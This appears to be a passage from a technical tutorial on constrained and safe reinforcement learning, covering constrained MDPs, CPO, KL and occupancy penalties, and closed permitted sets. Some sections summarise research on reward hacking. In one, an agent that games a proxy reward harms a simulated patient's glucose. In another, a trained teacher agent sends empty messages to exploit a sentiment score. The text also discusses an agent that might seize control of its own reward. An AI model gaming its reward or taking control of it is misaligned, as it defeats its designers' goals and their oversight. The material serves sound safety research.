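It also leaves the policy unrestricted in any state to which $x$ gives no visits, because the division there is 0/0. Policy A, for instance, is a valid solution of the programme, even though a robot following it would fall if it ever slid to Edge.

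*Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses the same approach for undiscounted long-run averages. Its linear programme assumes that the process is *unichain*, meaning that each policy leads to a single recurring group of states wherever the agent starts. Permanent failures usually break this assumption. For example, under policy A, a robot that starts at Depot stays at Depot forever and one that starts in Fallen stays in Fallen forever, so the policy has two recurring groups.

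### When the transition probabilities are unknown

Efroni and colleagues study an agent that has to learn the transitions, rewards and costs by acting. Their algorithm OptCMDP repeats three steps:

1. Estimate all of these quantities from the episodes so far, with a margin of error for each.
2. Consider every CMDP that lies within the margins, and find the policy and CMDP that together give the best result.
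3. Run that policy for an episode and add the data.

They call this choice optimistic. The agent assumes the best about a path it has hardly tried, so it tries the path and learns whether the assumption was right. The total excess cost over $K$ episodes then grows no faster than $\sqrt K$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average excess per episode therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

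At the pond, an optimistic agent would walk onto the ice to see whether it holds. The guarantee assumes that every episode starts from the same state, which is reasonable in a simulator but not for a robot that has fallen through the ice. Efroni and colleagues also mention a method by Zheng and Ratliff that satisfies the constraints throughout learning with high probability. It requires known transitions, a safe initial policy, and an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes irrecoverable states.

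The guarantee also depends on how constraint violations are summed. For OptCMDP, the bound counts only the violations. For two simpler algorithms that adjust a penalty weight on the constraint during learning, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sum, in which a very cautious episode can cancel out a dangerous one.

### What an average permits

Suppose a delivery vehicle makes a single decision. It can take a shortcut, which gives an average reward of 10 and fails 10% of the time, or a road, which gives a reward of 6 and never fails. The designer limits the failure rate to 5%.

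If $x$ is the probability of taking the shortcut, the linear programme is to maximise $10x+6(1-x)$ subject to $0.1x\le 0.05$ and $0\le x\le 1$. The reward rises with $x$, so the solution is the largest allowed value, $x=0.5$. The vehicle chooses between the two routes at random with equal probability and earns 8 on average.

No deterministic policy does as well, since always taking the shortcut breaks the limit and always taking the road earns only 6. Efroni and colleagues stress that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random, so the usual method of working backwards and picking the single best action in each state can fail.

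Flipping a coin doesn't make the shortcut any safer. Out of 1,000 trips, 500 take the shortcut and about 50 of those fail. Each of those 500 trips has twice the permitted risk, and the average meets the limit only because the other 500 have none. This seems acceptable if the failures are late parcels and the same company bears them all. It is much harder to defend if each trip carries a different passenger.

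An average can also hide differences between starting points. If half the episodes start in a town where the policy fails 10% of the time and half in a town where it never fails, the policy meets a 5% limit on average, even though its failure rate in the first town is twice the limit.

Raising the limit by one percentage point lets the vehicle use the shortcut 10 percentage points more often and earn 0.4 more reward on average, so the solution implies a penalty of 40 per failure. If we replace the constraint with this penalty, the shortcut is worth $10-0.1\times 40=6$, the same as the road. The vehicle always takes the shortcut if the penalty is lower and always takes the road if it is higher.

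Many practical methods search for this penalty weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, by raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is within it. Here, this would make the vehicle alternate between the shortcut and the road, so the coin toss between them would appear only as an average over the training run.

### Why discounting undercounts late failures

If a failure has a cost of 1 when it happens, a failure at step $t$ adds only $\gamma^t$ to the discounted cost. With $\gamma=0.99$, a failure at step 100 counts as 0.37. A policy that is certain to fail at step 300 has a discounted cost of 0.049 and passes a 5% limit. An agent can even reduce its measured cost by waiting before it takes a dangerous route.

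Applying a discount factor of 0.99 to the safety constraint makes sense if the interaction really has a 1% chance of ending at each step, since most runs would then end before step 300. Otherwise it is a mistake. For this reason, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) discount the reward but not the probability of failure in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

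Without discounting, a cost limit does bound the probability of failure. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Keeping that number below 0.05 therefore keeps the failure probability below 5%. This limit can be very conservative, though. A robot that falls in 1% of episodes and then lies on the ground for 100 steps averages one unsafe visit per episode, so it violates the 0.05 limit. A later section covers limits on the failure probability itself.

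### Limits on density and limits at every step

A designer may want to limit how much time an agent spends in a particular place, rather than limit a total cost. A *density constraint* caps the occupancy of a state or region, which adds one more linear inequality to the programme. Suppose the designer of the pond robot wants Edge to account for at most 30% of visits. Under Policy C, it accounts for 47%. The robot can meet the cap by walking at Depot only 48% of the time, which brings Edge to 30% and Depot to 70%.

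A ceiling on the expected time spent in a region is an expected-cost constraint, with a cost of 1 in that region and 0 elsewhere. A designer can set separate ceilings for many regions, so the agent cannot offset excess time near a school by spending less time near a hospital, as it could if the constraint applied to one weighted sum. But each ceiling limits only the average over runs, so a single run can still exceed it.

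A *state-wise constraint* applies to every step of every run. The vehicle at the junction shows the difference:

| Constraint | What it limits | Tossing a coin at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | one weighted sum over all visits | allowed at a limit of 5% |
| Density | the share of each chosen state | allowed if failure may have a 5% share |
| State-wise | every step of every run | not allowed, as the shortcut can fail |

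Wachi and colleagues list a version that limits the *expected* cost separately at each time step. The coin toss still satisfies this constraint because the expectation is over runs, so the constraint is less strict than its name may suggest.

All three constraints allow the same policies when the limit on an unsafe state is zero. The discounted occupancy of a state is a sum of terms that can't be negative, and discounting gives later visits less weight but never zero weight, so the sum is zero only if the policy never visits the state. The choice between these constraints therefore matters when the designer will accept some failures or can't avoid them.

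State-wise constraints bring back a version of the circularity when risk is unavoidable. Lee and colleagues want a deterministic policy, so that people can explain the robot's behavior, and they want its failure probability to stay below a limit from every state where this is possible. They show that the natural way of computing such a policy may never converge. In their example, failure lies at the left end of a short corridor and the goal at the right. The agent chooses left or right in one state, and sometimes moves the other way by accident. Each move carries a penalty of 1, so the agent prefers left, which finishes sooner.

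Suppose moves go as intended 60% of the time and the limit on the failure probability is 77%, an unrealistic figure chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. If the agent's current policy is to go right in a given state, going left once and then following that policy carries a total failure risk of 75%. That is within the limit, so the agent changes its policy to left. But it will now go left again whenever it returns to that state, which raises the risk of the same move to 79%. This exceeds the limit, so the agent switches back to right. The cycle repeats because each change of policy alters the risk that prompted it.

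### One price for every state

When states are continuous, as they are for a car, a state-wise constraint amounts to infinitely many constraints, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. Recent work trains a neural network to supply these multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why training with such a network tends to oscillate even more than training with a single multiplier.

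One problem is that a network that learns a high penalty for a dangerous state will also raise the penalty for safe states nearby. Another is that once the agent has learned to avoid a dangerous state, it stops producing data there, so later training can erase the penalty that kept it away.

Their method, ALaM, starts from the discounted number of future violations when the agent follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$. They call it $F^{\pi}(s)$. It is zero exactly when the agent never breaks the constraint from there, so discounting does no harm. The target for the price $\lambda(s)$ is

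$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{\lambda(s)+\rho F^{\pi}(s),\,0\},$$

where $\rho$ controls how strongly the method reacts. If the current price is 3, $\rho$ is 10 and $F^{\pi}(s)$ is 0.2, the new target is 5. The network then learns to match these targets by ordinary supervised regression. Earlier methods adjusted the network's parameters directly in the direction of the violation, which changes the prices by the wrong amounts because the network isn't linear. ALaM also adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, so that the policy feels a violation at once instead of waiting for the price to catch up.

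Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with a standard learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. They report that the combination beat leading safe reinforcement learning methods on safety and reward, and that training was more stable.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the method settles on is optimal. The proof assumes that the reward is concave and the violations convex as functions of the policy. That assumption fails for the pond if we treat the action probabilities as the policy, as the half-and-half mixture of A and C showed. They note that researchers usually get convexity by switching to occupancy measures, but that doing so here would be difficult. The reported success is therefore evidence that the method works on the tasks they tried, but the theorem adds little support for using it on systems like the pond.

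### What happens to the cost when the policy moves

A linear programme needs an unknown for every state-action pair, which is impractical for a robot with cameras. Developers instead train a neural network by making small changes to its parameters. Before each change, they need to know how it will affect the cost, but they only have data from the current policy.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) start from an exact formula. Let $J_C(\pi)$ be the discounted cost of policy $\pi$, and let the *advantage* $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the extra cost of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. Then for a new policy $\pi'$,

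$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The states in this average come from the new policy's visits, $d^{\pi'}$, which nobody knows yet. Their algorithm, CPO, uses the old policy's visits $d^{\pi}$ in their place. Achiam and colleagues bound the error that this can cause:

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\Big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(s)\Big].$$

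Here $D_{TV}(s)$ is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities at $s$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value of the average advantage under the new policy across all states.

The pond example shows why the extra term is needed. A cautious policy waits at Depot and would go back at Edge, and policy B changes both actions. Falling costs 1 per step, so switching to policy B raises the true cost by 7.29, but the estimate from the cautious policy's data is zero. This is because walking once from Depot is harmless if the robot then goes back, and the change at Edge has no weight when the cautious policy never visits Edge.

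The extra term corrects this, but by far too much. The advantage of "forward" at Edge is 8.1, and the bound is 1,458, although no policy can have a cost above 10. The bound is valid but too loose to be useful for such a large change.

CPO therefore takes small steps. Each update looks for the policy with the best estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit and whose average distance from the current policy is at most $\delta$. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action when the new policy chooses it. If the robot starts to walk occasionally, the next batch of data includes Edge, and the next estimate takes it into account. (With an irreversible failure, though, "occasionally" may already be too often.)

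The worst-case cost after an update exceeds the limit by

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, keeping the possible excess below 1 requires $\delta$ to be below about $5\times10^{-7}$. At a more practical $\delta=0.01$, the possible excess is 140, more than the largest discounted total of 100 for a cost between 0 and 1. Achiam and colleagues accept that the update with a full guarantee would take steps too small in practice, and they use CPO as an approximation. They trained networks with thousands of parameters to control simulated walking robots while enforcing constraints, so the method can work far outside the range where the bound is informative.

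### Staying close to a trusted policy

CPO compares each policy with the one just before it, so many small changes can add up to a large one. An alternative is to choose one trusted policy at the start and keep the agent close to it throughout. Language model developers do this when they train on human feedback. They subtract a penalty from the reward based on how far the model has moved from the one they started with, usually measured by the KL divergence between the two models' action probabilities.

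But a small average change in action probabilities can do great damage. For example, suppose a car reaches a bend above a ravine after ten steps. The trusted policy drives off the road there one time in a thousand, while a new policy, otherwise identical, does so half the time. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bend accounts for less than 1% of visits, so the average KL divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.025.

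Another policy takes the bend exactly as the trusted one does, but at every step chooses one of two equivalent, harmless actions 61% of the time instead of 50%. Its average divergence is 0.024. A limit on this average can't separate this policy from the previous one.

Their occupancy measures are very different. The reckless car spends 45% of its discounted time in the ravine, up from 0.09%. The KL divergence between the occupancy measures is 2.5, a hundred times its value for the harmless change. The gap is even larger under the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is the average ratio of new to old occupancy over the new policy's visits, minus 1. It is about 225 for the reckless car and 0.05 for the harmless one.

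Averaging hides the change at the bend. The limit of Cloete and colleagues in the previous section also concerns action probabilities, but it applies to each action in each state separately, so it would flag the 500-fold increase in the probability of leaving the road.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for occupancy limits in the context of *reward hacking*, where an agent scores highly on the reward the designer wrote down (the *proxy*) but does badly by the designer's true goal. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r>0$ over the states the trusted policy visits, and they count it as hacking if the trained agent gets less true reward than the trusted policy.

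Under this assumption, they prove a lower bound on the true improvement. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 over the trusted policy's visits. Then

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The derivation starts by splitting the proxy into $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder $W$, which has mean 0 and variance 1 on the trusted policy's visits. The agent can raise its proxy score by raising the true reward or by finding visits where $W$ is high. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the occupancy by $\chi^2$ can raise the average of $W$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This adds at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy score, so any further gain must come from the true reward.

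For example, let $r=0.8$. If the agent's proxy score rises by one standard deviation while $\chi^2$ is 1, its true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. For the reckless car, the proxy gain would have to exceed nine standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement. The bound also requires the agent to avoid every state-action pair that the trusted policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities cannot give a comparable guarantee.

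Both kinds of penalty were tested in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the glucose simulator, the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost the same as the trusted one, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

There is no known formula for the occupancy divergence in such systems, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs and used its output to estimate the ratio. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for each type of penalty, using its best version and strength. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

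| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The glucose result is the most convincing. The action penalty prevented the disaster but didn't improve on the trusted policy, while the occupancy penalty achieved most of the improvement possible from training on the true reward. In traffic, the gap between the two penalties is small, and a version of the occupancy penalty based on states without actions reached only −2.18. Choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have, although occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than action penalties.

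Estimating the occupancy requires data from the new policy, so the agent must run while the penalty is still taking effect. This is fine in a simulator, but in a hospital it poses the same problem as before.

For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, the two types of penalty are the same, because the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to start to differ as developers train language models on long conversations and tool use.

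### When the trusted policy is itself a prediction

All of this assumes that the trusted policy is available for comparison. For a language model, that would be the policy of people whose behaviour we trust, which we don't have. Developers instead measure closeness to a model that predicts what people would write. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this substitution can make the constraint ineffective.

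KL divergence has the advantage of being infinite for any policy that sometimes takes an action the reference policy never takes. More generally, an agent with a total budget of $b$ can make an outcome certain only if the reference policy produces it with probability at least $e^{-b}$. Budgets are in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms, and a budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. But a budget of $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ nats would let the reckless car drive into the ravine every time.

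Cohen and colleagues also show that limiting *total variation distance*, the measure in CPO's bound, would be worse. The agent would use all the permitted deviation on whatever behavior yields the most reward, even if the trusted policy never does it.

Closeness in KL divergence isn't transitive. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and a model of that person gives it a probability of 1%. The model is very good, because the divergence from the person to the model is only 0.01. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

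A good model would leave room for such actions because a careful predictor can't rule out much in an unfamiliar situation. Reinforcement learning can then seek out whatever the predictor hasn't ruled out. Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an idealised predictor called *Solomonoff induction*. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts, and assigns a prior weight of $2^{-n}$ to a hypothesis whose shortest program is $n$ bits long.

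For any event that has never happened before, such as the first email to a particular address, each hypothesis of the form "the person acts like this" has a counterpart of the form "the person acts like this until the event, then does whatever earns the most reward". Describing the counterpart takes $\Delta$ extra bits, which cover the definition of the reward, a description of the event, a number that the search for the high-reward policy needs as input, and a fixed amount of code.

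The longer hypothesis starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the shorter one. Both make the same predictions until the event, so earlier data cannot change that ratio. When the event occurs, the predictor still gives reward-seeking behaviour a weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. An agent can then switch to that behaviour for a one-off penalty of about $\Delta$ bits, however well the real people behaved.

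More training data help only because the simple events occur along the way, and the events that remain take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Concluding that this is dangerous requires further assumptions. Near-maximal reward has to be bad, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward, and the agent has to be clever enough to find that out. The size of $\Delta$ also matters. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, less than four characters of text and surely too little for the programs in question. But the theorem concerns a budget for the agent's whole lifetime, and an agent given a new 20 nats for each conversation would have about 290 bits after ten conversations.

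No real model is a Solomonoff predictor, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations with a student. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the teacher's reference policy. The teacher was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, which another model scored from 0 to 1. Each episode lasted 256 tokens (word fragments). They built the agent so that its KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a set budget per episode. They kept three agents with a budget of 20 nats and three with 10, after discarding one that had learned to get little reward.

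The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message tends to draw an empty reply, which counts as neutral and scores 0.5. The first few empty messages used most of the budget. After that, the reference model predicted more of them, so continuing used almost no more of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges.

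GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model's teacher above the 10-nat agent in 85% of cases and above the 20-nat agent in 89%. Longer episodes with the same total budget had a smaller budget per token, yet empty messages were as common as before at 10 nats and more common at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

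Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats away from real teachers while within 10 nats of the model. They did not measure this rate, however, and Mixtral's training text may well include broken transcripts with blank turns. They also say that the experiment leaves one step of the argument untested, since silence is simple for reasons other than earning the most reward. The experiment does show a trained agent diverging from the model once to enter a simple pattern, then staying there with almost no further divergence. The proof depends on this step.

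Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any hypothesis that remains plausible given the data. Suppose that under one hypothesis a person waits 90% of the time and walks 10%, and under another the person always waits. The policy then gives waiting a probability of 90% and walking 0%. With the remaining 10% probability, the agent asks a human for help.

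As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, this reference never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action, so a policy that stays within a given budget of the reference also stays within that budget of the person. The true hypothesis stays in the set with high probability if the set is large enough. A larger set also leads to more disagreement and more requests for help, but the probability of asking goes to zero over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large models.

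*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* takes a different approach to the same goal, using an agent that hands control to a safe mentor whenever its predicted reward falls below a threshold. Its safety theorem concerns new events like those in Cohen and colleagues' proof, and guarantees that the agent's own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has.

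## What makes a set of state-action pairs safe for every policy that stays inside it?

A limit on visits applies to one policy at a time. A designer can instead list the actions the robot may take in each state before anyone trains a policy. If the list meets two conditions, no policy that keeps to it can reach an unsafe state.

Call the list a *permitted set*, $Z$. It contains state-action pairs, and it *covers* a state if it contains at least one action for that state. $Z$ is *closed* if

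1. it covers no unsafe state, and
2. for every pair $(s,a)$ in $Z$, it covers every state $s'$ with $p(s'\mid s,a)>0$.

So a permitted action can lead only to states where the agent again has a permitted action. Here are four permitted sets at the pond:

| Permitted set | Closed? |
|---|---|
| (Depot, wait) | yes |
| (Depot, walk), (Edge, back) | yes |
| (Depot, wait), (Depot, walk) | no: "walk" leads to Edge, which the set doesn't cover |
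| (Depot, walk), (Edge, forward) | no: "forward" leads to Ice, which the set doesn't cover |

Terminology varies here too. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) uses "closed" for the second condition alone and calls a closed set with no dangerous actions a "safe set". *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) calls such a safe set a "control constraint".

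### Why no policy can leave a closed set

If a policy starts in a state that $Z$ covers and only chooses actions that $Z$ permits, we can show by induction on time that $Z$ covers every state it visits.

By assumption, $Z$ covers the agent's state at time 0. If $Z$ covers the state at time $t$, the agent has at least one permitted action and chooses one. By condition 2, $Z$ covers every state that could come next, so it covers the state at time $t+1$. By induction, $Z$ covers the state at every time step, and by condition 1 none of these states is unsafe.

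The proof holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions. The agent may choose at random, base its choice on the past, or change its policy halfway through training. It stays safe even if it is trying to fall over. The proof also holds for episodes of any length, whereas the bound of Cloete and colleagues weakens with every step.

Mixing two policies is no longer a problem if both keep to $Z$ in every state it covers. Each action of the mixture comes from one of the two, so the mixture keeps to $Z$ too. The mixture of A and C fell because A would choose "forward" at Edge, and no closed set contains the pair (Edge, forward).

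### Why a list of forbidden states is not enough

A rule that forbids only the actions that lead directly to Fallen lets the robot onto the ice, where every action is forbidden. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the same point about such rules in general, and Roderick and colleagues call the problem "delayed danger".

The robot could look further ahead, but as Massiani and colleagues point out, ruling out failure by prediction requires looking ahead for an unknown number of steps. Suppose the ice is three steps wide, so that a robot that goes forward at Edge spends three steps on the ice and falls on the fourth. If the robot checks only three steps ahead, it will approve "forward". Eisele and colleagues use a fixed horizon like this, so a state from which failure is certain but distant can still count as viable. With a closed set, the agent needs to look only one step ahead, because the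 set already accounts for the later steps.

How much a one-step check misses depends on the system. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) studies a simple model of running in which a body bounces on a springy leg and the controller picks the leg's landing angle once per stride. The runner fails if the body hits the ground or starts moving backwards. In this model, nearly every landing that avoids immediate failure also leaves the runner in a recoverable state. In the gas turbine of Hans and colleagues, by contrast, the reward was still high when damage had already become unavoidable.

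### Computing the largest closed set

For a system with finitely many states, the following procedure finds the largest closed set:

1. Start with all the states that the designer has not declared unsafe.
2. Delete every state that has no action certain to lead to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, permit the actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

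If $K_i$ is the set of states that remain after $i$ rounds, step 2 is

$$K_{i+1}=\{\,s\in K_i : \text{some action } a \text{ has } p(K_i\mid s,a)=1\,\}.$$

In the pond example, we start with the states Depot, Edge and Ice. The first round deletes Ice, because every action there leads to Fallen. The second round deletes nothing, because the robot can wait at Depot and go back at Edge. Step 4 then permits (Depot, wait), (Depot, walk) and (Edge, back). It excludes (Edge, forward) because Ice was deleted.

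If the ice is three steps wide, the first round deletes the last stretch of ice, the second deletes the middle one, and the third deletes the one next to Edge. After $i$ rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can be sure of avoiding failure for at least $i$ more steps. The procedure must stop, because every round except the last deletes at least one state.

The result is the largest closed set because it contains every closed set $Z$. Step 1 deletes none of the states $Z$ covers, since none is unsafe. As long as all of these states remain, each has an action in $Z$ that can lead only to states $Z$ covers, so the next round deletes none of them. Once the deletions stop, step 4 permits every pair in $Z$, because each pair can lead only to states that remain.

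Heim and Spröwitz do the same calculation with pairs instead of states. They start with all the pairs that don't fail immediately, remove those that lead to a state with no remaining pair, and repeat. The result doesn't depend on any policy, so they can use it to compare robot designs before anyone writes a controller. They compared a leg that has a linear spring to a jointed leg that has a spring in its knee. Both legs had the same recoverable states, but the jointed leg had many more permitted landing angles.

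Extra permitted actions matter because real controllers make mistakes. If each state has only one permitted action, only one deterministic policy is safe, and any error takes the system out of the set. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) quantifies this room for error as the volume of the permitted set. At the pond, Depot has two permitted actions and Edge has only one, so a wrong choice at Edge is fatal.

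The procedure requires certainty. If the robot could cross the ice safely 99 times out of 100, the first round would still delete Ice. In a system with chance, then, an irrecoverable state is one from which no policy can be sure of avoiding failure, and the agent may still get away with it. (A later section looks at what to do when every action carries some risk.)

### Combining permitted sets

The union of two closed sets is closed. Each pair in the union comes from one of the two sets, and that set covers every state the pair can lead to, so the union does too. Neither set covers an unsafe state, so the union doesn't either. The same argument works for any number of sets, so the union of all closed sets is a closed set that contains every other. The deletion procedure must find this set.

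Unlike the union, the intersection of two closed sets need not be closed. Suppose the robot can also "stand" at Edge, which keeps it there. One engineer approves walking at Depot and going back at Edge. Another approves walking at Depot and standing at Edge. Both sets are closed. If a manager allows only what both engineers approved, the robot can walk to Edge but has no permitted action there. Allowing anything that either engineer approved would be safe.

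Removing pairs from a closed set can also make it unsafe. If the designer removes (Edge, back) because they worry about going near the pond, they must also remove (Depot, walk) to keep the set safe.

The largest set also leaves out nothing that a perfectly safe policy needs. Suppose a policy is certain to avoid failure from its starting state. Collect every state-action pair that it has some chance of using at some point:

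- None of the states in the collection is unsafe, since the policy would then have some chance of reaching an unsafe state.
- Each pair can lead only to states that the policy has some chance of reaching. The policy must do something in each of these states, so the collection covers them.

The collection is therefore closed, so the largest closed set contains it. A designer who tolerates no failures loses no reward by restricting the agent to the largest closed set, because every policy that never fails already stays within it in the states it visits.

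This applies only at states the policy visits. Policy A uses only (Depot, wait), so it passes, just as it satisfied the linear programme. To reject A, the designer must require the robot to obey the permitted set at Edge too.

That stricter requirement helps when the model is slightly wrong. If waiting at Depot occasionally slides the robot to Edge, as in an earlier example, a robot following A will eventually fall. The three pairs already cover Edge, so they still form a closed set after this change, and a robot whose policy obeys them in both states will still never fall.

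### Where did the dependence on the policy go?

"Walk" at Depot is harmless under C and disastrous under B, yet the permitted set contains it without reference to any policy. The set can do this because "walk" is safe provided that the robot also takes a permitted action when it gets to Edge. Policy B takes the permitted action at Depot but then takes one outside the set at Edge.

So we judge each pair on the assumption that the agent will respect all the others. This is sound even though it may look circular, with "walk" depending on "back" and "back" depending on there being a permitted action at Depot. The agent makes its choices in order, so if the robot ever left the set, there would be a first step at which it did. Up to then it was in a state that the set covers, so either it chose an action outside the set, which the agent's obedience rules out, or a permitted action led to a state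 that the set doesn't cover, which closure rules out.

The definition refers to itself, because a pair belongs to the set only if it leads to states that the set covers. Several sets satisfy this condition, including the empty set and the one that only lets the robot wait, so we use the largest.

The calculation also converges, unlike the corridor example of Lee and colleagues, where each change to the policy altered the numbers that had prompted it. The deletion procedure checks only whether each state has *some* action that stays inside the remaining set. Deleting a state can make other states fail this check but can never make a deleted state pass it, so deleted states are never restored.

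### States that are safe under one policy

The dependence on the policy returns if we ask which states are safe under a particular policy. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ for the probability that a policy $\pi$ starting in $s$ ever violates the safety constraint, and

$$V_h^*(s)=\inf_{\pi}V_h^{\pi}(s)$$

for the lowest value that any policy can achieve or approach. At the pond, these are:

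| Starting state | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fallen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* calls the states with a zero in a policy's column that policy's *feasible set*. The states with a zero in the last column are the recoverable states. A policy's feasible set is always a subset of the recoverable set and can be much smaller. The feasible set can change whenever the policy does, whereas the recoverable set depends only on the environment and the designer's labels.

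With infinitely many actions, the infimum of the failure probability over policies can be zero even though no policy achieves it. For example, suppose a robot on the ice can choose any positive whole number $n$ and then crosses safely with probability $1-1/n$. Its risk of failure is $1/n$, which can be arbitrarily small but never zero. Ice then counts as recoverable under the definition with the infimum, although the deletion procedure would remove it.

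Another definition, in *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024), counts a starting state as viable if, for every outcome of chance events, *some* sequence of actions satisfies the constraints. As written, this lets the actions depend on chance events that haven't happened yet. Suppose the robot has to pick one of two lanes across the ice, and a coin toss then decides which lane cracks. Whichever way the coin lands, one lane is safe, so the state counts as viable. But the robot has to choose before the toss, so it can't be sure of avoiding a fall.

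Many practical methods use one policy's feasible set to build a permitted set for all other policies. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, count an action as safe if some policy could take over afterwards and satisfy the constraints whatever the random outcomes. They write that this policy would ideally be the one the agent is following, but that engineers typically choose a fixed backup in advance to save computation. An action is then permitted if it can lead only to states from which the backup is safe.

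This gives a closed set, because the backup's own action is always available in the next state. The agent never has to follow the backup, but the size of the set depends on how good the backup is. The set contains all three pairs if the backup is C, but only waiting at Depot if it is A, because the robot would fall if it followed A from Edge.

If the designer only wants to correct one known policy, an even looser constraint can be enough. Suppose the robot always takes the allowed action closest to the one its original policy selects. The set then has to exclude "forward" at Edge if the original policy is B, but it can allow "forward" there if the original policy is C, because C never selects it.

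Massiani and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For a constraint to produce the same corrected policy as the largest closed set, it must include the actions that the corrected policy uses and exclude every fatal action that is at least as close to the original policy's choice as the corrected action is. They call these fatal actions the *critical set*, and all other fatal actions can stay in the constraint.

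They tested this on a simulated hovering craft with one state variable and one action variable. With a simple linear controller as the original policy, the constraint left out 43% of the largest permitted set, but the resulting actions differed from the ideal ones by only 2% of the action range on average. When the original policy chose actions at random, the constraint had to recover all but 9% of the set. The saving is therefore real, but it depends on the original policy, so an engineer who replaces C with B has to work out the constraint again.

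### Deriving a set and specifying one directly

So far we have worked out the permitted actions from a list of unsafe states. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a *derived* safe action set. The alternative is a *specified* set, which the designer writes down directly, for example by capping a motor's power.

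In their formula, an action is safe if every state it can lead to is in the set of safe states:

$$\mathcal{A}_s(s)=\{\,a : \text{every possible next state is in } \mathcal{S}_s\,\}.$$

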